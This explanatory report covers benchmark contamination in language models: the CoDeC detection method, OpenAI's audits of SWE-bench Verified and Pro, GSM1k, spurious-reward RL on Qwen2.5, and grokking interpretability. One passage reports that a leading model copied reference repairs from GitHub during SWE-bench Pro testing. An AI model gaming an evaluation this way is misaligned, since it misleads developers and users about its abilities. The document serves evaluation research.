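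Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the score. A model that improves on new murder mysteries of the MuSR type has become better at those mysteries. People usually take such a gain as evidence of better reasoning in general, which is a mistake. During training, a developer can guard against this misreading by tracking a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the first score rises after a change in the data mix, the improvement is probably narrow.

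Most of the evidence that reworded questions raise scores comes from fine-tuning. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) reports that a Mistral model gained about 17 points on MMLU from exact copies of test questions, and the same from reworded versions. These gains were on the leaked questions, so they don't show how much duplicates help with the rest of a benchmark.

### When the training data is secret

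Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models. They can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test, for instance by prompting it to reproduce solutions, but this is unreliable for a single question. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026), on a competition to identify the training data of programming models, still describes the task as an open problem.

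Judging a whole dataset at once is easier. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoDeC, which measures whether showing a model examples from a dataset helps it predict others. A question from a benchmark the model has never seen usually makes the next one easier to predict, because the two share a style and format. If the benchmark was in the training data, the extra question adds no new information and can disrupt what the model has memorised.

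CoDeC first measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a text $x_i$. It then puts another randomly chosen text from the same dataset in front and measures again. The change is $\Delta(x_i)$, and the contamination score is the share of the *N* texts for which the change is negative:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(\Delta(x_i) < 0\right)$$

If the extra text lowers the model's confidence on 85 of 100 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

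In tests on 13 models whose training data is known, CoDeC scored a dataset from the training data higher than one the model wasn't trained on in 99.9% of comparisons, against 75.7% for a score based on the model's loss. But the training datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the others were mostly benchmarks, books and recent texts. The tests therefore don't show that CoDeC can detect a benchmark that leaked a few times into trillions of tokens.

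Evidence suggests that CoDeC partly detects familiarity with a kind of text. In OLMo 7B, CoDeC scores had almost reached their final values after 2% of training, when the model could have read only a small part of each dataset. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score on others the model had not seen. This makes CoDeC sensitive to reworded questions, which n-gram filters miss, but a high score can't prove that the test itself leaked.

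In one real case, CoDeC did separate training problems from test problems. Alibaba deliberately trained its Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's training problems, after filtering out those that overlapped heavily with the test set. One of the small models had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training problems and 27% on the test set.

Zawalski and colleagues then applied CoDeC to more than 40 models. Most scores were well below 80%, but Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 84% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that score has a standard error of about 7 points and isn't clearly above the warning threshold.

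Phi-4's score of 70% on the HellaSwag test questions stands out more, because no model outside the Phi family scored above 13%. Microsoft had filtered Phi-4's data against HellaSwag, so the data probably contained few exact copies of the test questions. The score could come from reworded questions or from training on HellaSwag's separate training set, on which Phi-4 scored 82%.

A low score doesn't rule out that a benchmark was in the training data. Labels such as "Question:" lower the score if they were missing from the training data, even when the rest of the text was there. Larger models also tend to score lower, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to less reliance on memorisation, so a large model might get a low score even on a benchmark that had leaked.

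High scores can also be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and switch to a chat. Highly varied datasets can reach 60% without any leak. An older method avoids some of these problems by comparing the suspect dataset with similar text that the model has not seen, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that the method gives false positives when the two sets of text differ in kind. CoDeC doesn't need comparison text, but it needs the probabilities of the tokens in a given text, which the providers of many commercial models don't reveal.

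## An audit of a benchmark in use: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Anyone can examine the public tests that developers use to compare models, even when a model's training data is secret. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. It then advised against using Verified and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

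### How a task is built

Every SWE-bench task comes from a bug that a programmer has already fixed. The programmer also submitted tests for the fix. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its repair.

The programmers wrote these tests to check their own repair, so the tests may reject other repairs that work just as well. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks to remove unfair ones. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them raised a serious objection. 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

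### The plateau near 80%

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty.

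The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks. One task was to add type information to the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentioned. A model that added the feature without a function of that name failed with an import error.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in the function `nthroot_mod`, which missed a solution to certain equations. The original programmer had fixed three faults in that function at once, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

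About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model can pass them fairly, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The best model scored only 2.7 points below that, so the benchmark itself caused at least part of the plateau. The 59.4% fault rate can't be assumed for the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those consistently, although some of their tests could be too lenient.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the bug report didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

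This makes scores near 80% hard to interpret. Suppose the 31 tasks are all among the 82 faulty ones, and two models each solve 404 tasks, for a score of 80.8%. The first solves 404 of the 418 sound tasks (97%) and none of the faulty ones. The second solves 31 faulty tasks from memory and 373 sound ones (89%), so it has 45 sound tasks left to learn, compared with 14 for the first. If the second model learned some of those 45 while forgetting leaked answers, its score could stay flat even though it was improving.

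### Asking models to recite the answer

Solving an unfair task is only indirect evidence of a leak, so OpenAI also tested what models could recall. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference repair and tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could vary its prompts, change the tested model's general instructions, or write the first words of an answer for that model to continue.

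After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. GPT-5 had the solution and might have revealed it, so a second judge checked for this in every case rated as strong contamination. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the examples they published.

For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the repair or specific wording from the task description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames and the line numbers of the change. Given an identifier and part of a sentence about logins without a username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added in the repair, which also covered a missing password.

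The example from Opus is weaker. Opus quoted a comment and the code below it word for word, but the repair had deleted those lines, so Opus could have learned them from any older copy of the project. Opus could also read in the question that the repair stopped the conversion those lines performed.

A model that recites a distinctive fix must have seen it in training, but the recitation doesn't show how much that exposure raised the model's score. The model may recite a one-line fix that it could easily have worked out, and it may benefit from having seen a fix that it can't recite. OpenAI wrote that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but it didn't say how much more likely. It also published examples of recitation without saying how many tasks each model could recite.

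Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by disguising the code. They renamed files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the bug reports. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks selected for the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by at most 2.

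The disguise itself might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 17.27% (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the model had solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

The experiment also measures familiarity with whole projects, not just knowledge of leaked repairs. A programmer who knows Django well would also struggle if someone renamed everything in it, and relying on that knowledge isn't cheating. The drop in scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of leaked answers.

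### The replacement

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination first among the problems the benchmark was meant to address. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and its bug reports come with added written requirements that give models more information about what the tests check. OpenAI's recall test also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete repair.

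A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the required behaviour. One task asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. In another, the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

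OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so there was no plateau to raise suspicion. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

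Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without the verdict on each task. Other developers need those verdicts to recalculate their scores using only the tasks that OpenAI judged sound.

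### How scores passed the ceiling

The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although the maximum would be about 70% if no model could pass a broken task. This is partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are so lenient that they accept incomplete repairs, and these tasks don't lower the maximum score. The table applies this correction to OpenAI's figures.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
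|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no model can pass them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is lenient tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if models can pass those too | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Both corrected ceilings are still below 80.3%, so a model with that score must have passed at least 26 of the remaining broken tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second.

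The same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for the earlier Opus 4.6. To reach that score, Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged faulty, even if it solved all the others. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and wasn't sure that 93.9% was possible.

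Models can guess some of the unstated requirements. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct repair would fail the tests. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the unflagged tasks.

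Four of the flagged tasks came from a set that human reviewers had considered fine. Their tests required a particular choice, such as an exact error message, but nearly all the top submissions made it. Programmers follow conventions, and a model that has read a lot of code may follow the same ones. We can't tell from a pass alone whether the model guessed the detail or remembered it.

Models can also look up the answer during the test, even if their training data is uncontaminated. SWE-bench Pro's makers found that one leading model had copied the reference repair from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. After they blocked access, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer passed make up 15.6% of the benchmark. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from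 the projects' histories.

Strict and lenient tests can also offset each other. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 repairs that had failed. Of these, 61% passed the new tests, enough to raise some submissions' scores by 12 points. Some of those repairs may still be wrong. When they required the model to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks as well, 29% of the failed repairs passed.

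For errors in the other direction, they cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and rejected about 20% of the repairs that the original tests had accepted. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 7.8%, from a study of three systems. At the higher rate, stronger tests would lower a score of 75% by about 15 points, while fairer tests could raise it by up to 12. If the gain were close to 12 points, the two errors would nearly cancel and the score would be about right, but they might not cancel at the next checkpoint.

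### Replies from the makers and other laboratories

SWE-bench Pro's makers released a repaired version in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together, these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. However, for 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files. When the instructions left out something that the tests required, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text.

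Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 remaining tasks, a score of 99.4%. Newer models account for some of the rise from 80.3%, but fairer grading also contributed. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system that Dan and colleagues tried had failed the old version of 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The faults had made the models look further from saturating the benchmark than they were.

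The repair process may also have raised the scores somewhat. Dan and colleagues looked for faults partly by examining tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so they were more likely to notice a fault that hurt these models than one that helped them. Scores on the 51 hard tasks they selected range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't separate the top four systems.

Other laboratories have acknowledged the risk of memorisation but still report scores. Ganhotra quotes footnotes to that effect from the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic had Claude estimate the probability that each repair was memorised. Claude looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination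 didn't explain the model's improvement.

That check is well suited to finding copied repairs, but it could miss the memorization that helps most with strict tests. A model that has memorized only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the repair itself, which leaves very little copied text to detect.

The repaired SWE-bench Pro has a similar limitation. Dan and colleagues blocked access to GitHub during the test, but the public fixes are older than the models, which may have learned them in training. A score of 99.4% could therefore still include some memorised answers. To find out how many, a developer would have to test the same models on comparable tasks written after the models' training data was collected.

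## Newly written tests, and the reinforcement learning gains they failed to confirm

Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't have leaked into it. Researchers can therefore write new questions that match an old benchmark in style and difficulty, and test the same model on both. If the model scores clearly higher on the old questions, that score probably overstates how well it can answer new ones. Researchers can make this comparison without access to the training data, as long as the two tests are equally hard.

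### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI paid people to write a new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a given number of calculation steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a final audit, and a selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

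| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

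Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Harder questions can't easily explain this, because Claude 3 Opus and Math-Shepherd had similar scores on the old problems, but Claude 3 Opus did 2 points better on the new ones and Math-Shepherd did 7 points worse. This contrast is more convincing than the direct check of difficulty, in which 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems.

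The gap for any one model is less certain. Its standard error is about 2 points for a model that solves half the problems, and it also varies with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples and the answer format, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

Leaked questions explain only part of the pattern. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or kept whichever checkpoint scored best on it. Choosing checkpoints this way can inflate the score even if the training data contains no test questions.

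A small gap between scores on the old and new problems doesn't rule out a leak. GPT-4o could solve 93% of the new problems, so memorised answers could have added at most about 7 points to its score on the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the old problems out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen some of them before.

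### Random rewards that raised a score

The clearest case of a benchmark misleading researchers during training involves Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on one collection of mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500. Their algorithm, GRPO, draws several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers changed only the reward rule between runs.

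| Rule for rewarding an answer | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

When coin tosses decided the rewards, the score rose from 49.4% to about 71%. On a training curve, this would look like success, although the rewards contained no information about mathematics.

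AIME, an American mathematics competition, has new problems every year. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. The 2025 problems appeared after the training data of all the models had been fixed. On these, flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem. Random and wrong rewards also rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families.

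### Recall of leaked questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the start of one question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7.

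Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions but none from AIME 2025 or from LiveMathBench, a set of 100 newer problems. This is strong evidence that AIME 2024 questions leaked into its training data, because a model that completed questions only because their wording was predictable should also complete some new ones.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether random rewards would help on questions that couldn't have leaked. They generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. The answers had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

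$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the right answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 50 and the model gives 50.2, the reward is 0.898.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When correct answers earned the lowest rewards, performance collapsed.

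Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised questions. But the new test differed from MATH-500 in content as well as age. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long-decimal arithmetic, so training with random rewards could fail to raise scores on the new test even if the MATH-500 gains had nothing to do with recall.

### A way of working the model already had

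Shao and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that training raised scores by making the model write code more often. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, even though it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the model had used code for every question with the same accuracy as before, its score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%, which would account for about half the observed gain.

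They also made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo 2 models they tried, which is consistent with random rewards failing on those families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept its accuracy when the numbers in benchmark problems changed. It could have memorised a method, but memorised final answers couldn't explain this result.

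Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for using the answer box stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

Rewards set by coin toss should push a habit's probability up and down equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits under such rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes but lets downward ones through. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping does the reverse. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at 85%. Its probability can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so it can reach only the lower limit, where the net push is upwards. Likely tokens therefore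 become likelier, which would strengthen a memorised answer just as well as a habit of writing code, so the effect doesn't favour either explanation.

Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Shao's team reported in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. But a better prompt could bring out memorised answers as well as skill, so this comparison doesn't separate the two.

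### Later replications

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the random-reward experiment several times and disputes both clipping and contamination as explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes got worse. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gains without clipping, but they also found that those runs could improve or get worse by chance.

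Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen2.5 family. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, with 1.5 billion weights, didn't improve in the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more and that contamination doesn't account for the gains, but they note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, the main benchmark in their experiments. Their results therefore show that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but leave open whether the gains would appear without it.

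*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the skill already existed. An OLMo 2 checkpoint received random rewards while training on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training material contained no real problems for the models to recognise, so the instruction itself must have brought out something useful.

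In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers. They measured its perplexity at four checkpoints during training that rewarded wrong answers. On MATH-500, perplexity fell on the answers but rose on the full text, which included the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. The researchers could also strengthen or suppress the gains by scaling particular neurons in the middle layers.

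Yan and colleagues' method assumes part of its conclusion, though. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question that the model solved by using code more often would also count. On LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean control, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this smaller gain to better formatting or existing abilities.

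*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the completed questions are hard to explain without a leak, and recall alone doesn't easily explain the effect of the Python opening on Qwen. Either way, the small gains on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench suggest that random rewards did little to improve the model's ability to solve new problems. Shao and colleagues write in a revised abstract from February 2026 that the gains from such rewards don't reflect real improvements in capability.

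"Spurious Rewards" recommends using random rewards as a control and testing on several model families. In the paper's own experiment, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That difference is a rough estimate of what the model learned from the correct rewards, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. With correct rewards, the model eventually used less code as its natural-language answers improved.

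### Practising the format

A new test can also miss distortion caused by practice on similar problems rather than by leaked questions. GSM1k has the same format as GSM8K, so a model that has practised this kind of problem will do well on both and show no gap. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). It includes adding question-and-answer templates to pretraining data and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models unfair.

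They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and modelled accuracy as

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *C* is the computing used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and *r* the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

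To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically significant.

Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, helped separate the effect of practice from that of memorised questions. They are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, and newer models had no significant advantage under that scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Because the questions were the same, memorisation is unlikely to explain the advantage.

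The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and a format. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, the fine-tuning could have let older ones catch up, and the equal scores would not show the earlier difference in ability.

As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models more practice on task data, sudden rises in scores with model size also gradually disappeared, including on MMLU, where changing the metric hadn't been enough. A developer could use the same correction within a single run by fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on the same task data before testing it. If a jump in the original curve came from question templates in that week's training data, it should shrink or disappear. This would take more compute than ordinary testing, and it would measure what each checkpoint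 can do after practice rather than what it does now.

### How long a new test stays new

Matching difficulty is harder with competition problems than with GSM1k, because one year's problems aren't written to match the previous year's. Comparisons are also noisy because each set has few problems. For a model that solves about half of each set, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem AIME sets has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Generated arithmetic can supply as many questions as needed, but tests only a narrow skill. A newly written question can still have a reworded duplicate in the training data.

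New tests also stop being new quickly. AIME 2025 was new for Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 could have it in its training data. Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private and promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. It still had to send problems to other companies' servers to test their models, so it held some back in case the rest leaked. Even within a single training run, a test can stop being new when the developer moves from pretraining to a later stage with more recently collected data.

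## Small models whose learning can be followed from the inside

Internal signals could make developers less dependent on new test questions, but only if they show what a model is learning. The best evidence that some signals show this comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Researchers can work out exactly what such a network has learned, then check earlier checkpoints to see when each part of it appeared.

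### Progress while accuracy stays at chance

In a problem called sparse parity, a network receives 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and has to learn that the right answer is the product of three of them, without being told which three. A network that has found two of the three relevant positions still gets only half its answers right, the same as guessing, because the third number flips the product's sign half the time.

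In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on such problems, with new examples at every step. Most of the networks stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%.

None of a million runs succeeded early. If a curve like this came from blind search, with the weights wandering at random until they hit on the right positions, some runs would have succeeded early by luck. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

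Barak and colleagues found that the gradient favours the relevant positions from the start. This can be worked out by hand for a case with five numbers, of which only the first two matter. Suppose a single neuron starts with all its weights at 1 and outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaged over all 32 possible inputs, one training step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. This happens even though the neuron is too simple to compute the product of the first two numbers.

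The difference shrinks as the inputs get longer. With four relevant positions, doubling the length makes the difference about 2.8 times smaller, so telling it from noise takes more examples. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised network with long inputs, the flat stretch takes up nearly all of the training time. The network takes far longer to go from 50% to 51% accuracy than from 51% to 100%.

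The largest change in any single weight since the start of training made the progress visible. It grew gradually while accuracy stayed at chance, and it looked different when the network trained on pure noise. Measuring it requires neither the correct answers nor knowledge of the relevant positions. But these networks had only one thing to learn. In a language model learning thousands of things at once, a large change in a weight wouldn't show which skill was developing.

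### Grokking and the circuit behind it

A different kind of delay, known as grokking, occurs when a network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples. The network soon gets all of them right but fails on nearly all others, and it learns to answer those only much later. Barak and colleagues saw grokking in sparse parity when they limited the number of examples, but the best-understood case is modular addition.

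In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on these pairs quickly reached 100%, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

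Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself when the hand passes the top. For numbers *a* and *b*, the network's score for a possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

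where *k* takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each of these key frequencies corresponds to a clock whose hand moves *k* hours for every unit. All five terms reach their maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For wrong answers they tend to cancel out.

Experiments on the network supported this account. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies in its output scores cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten matching directions from its activations instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

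They then built two measures from this knowledge and applied them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are left in the output, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general method, because a network that relies on memorised answers performs almost as well without those frequencies.

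| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

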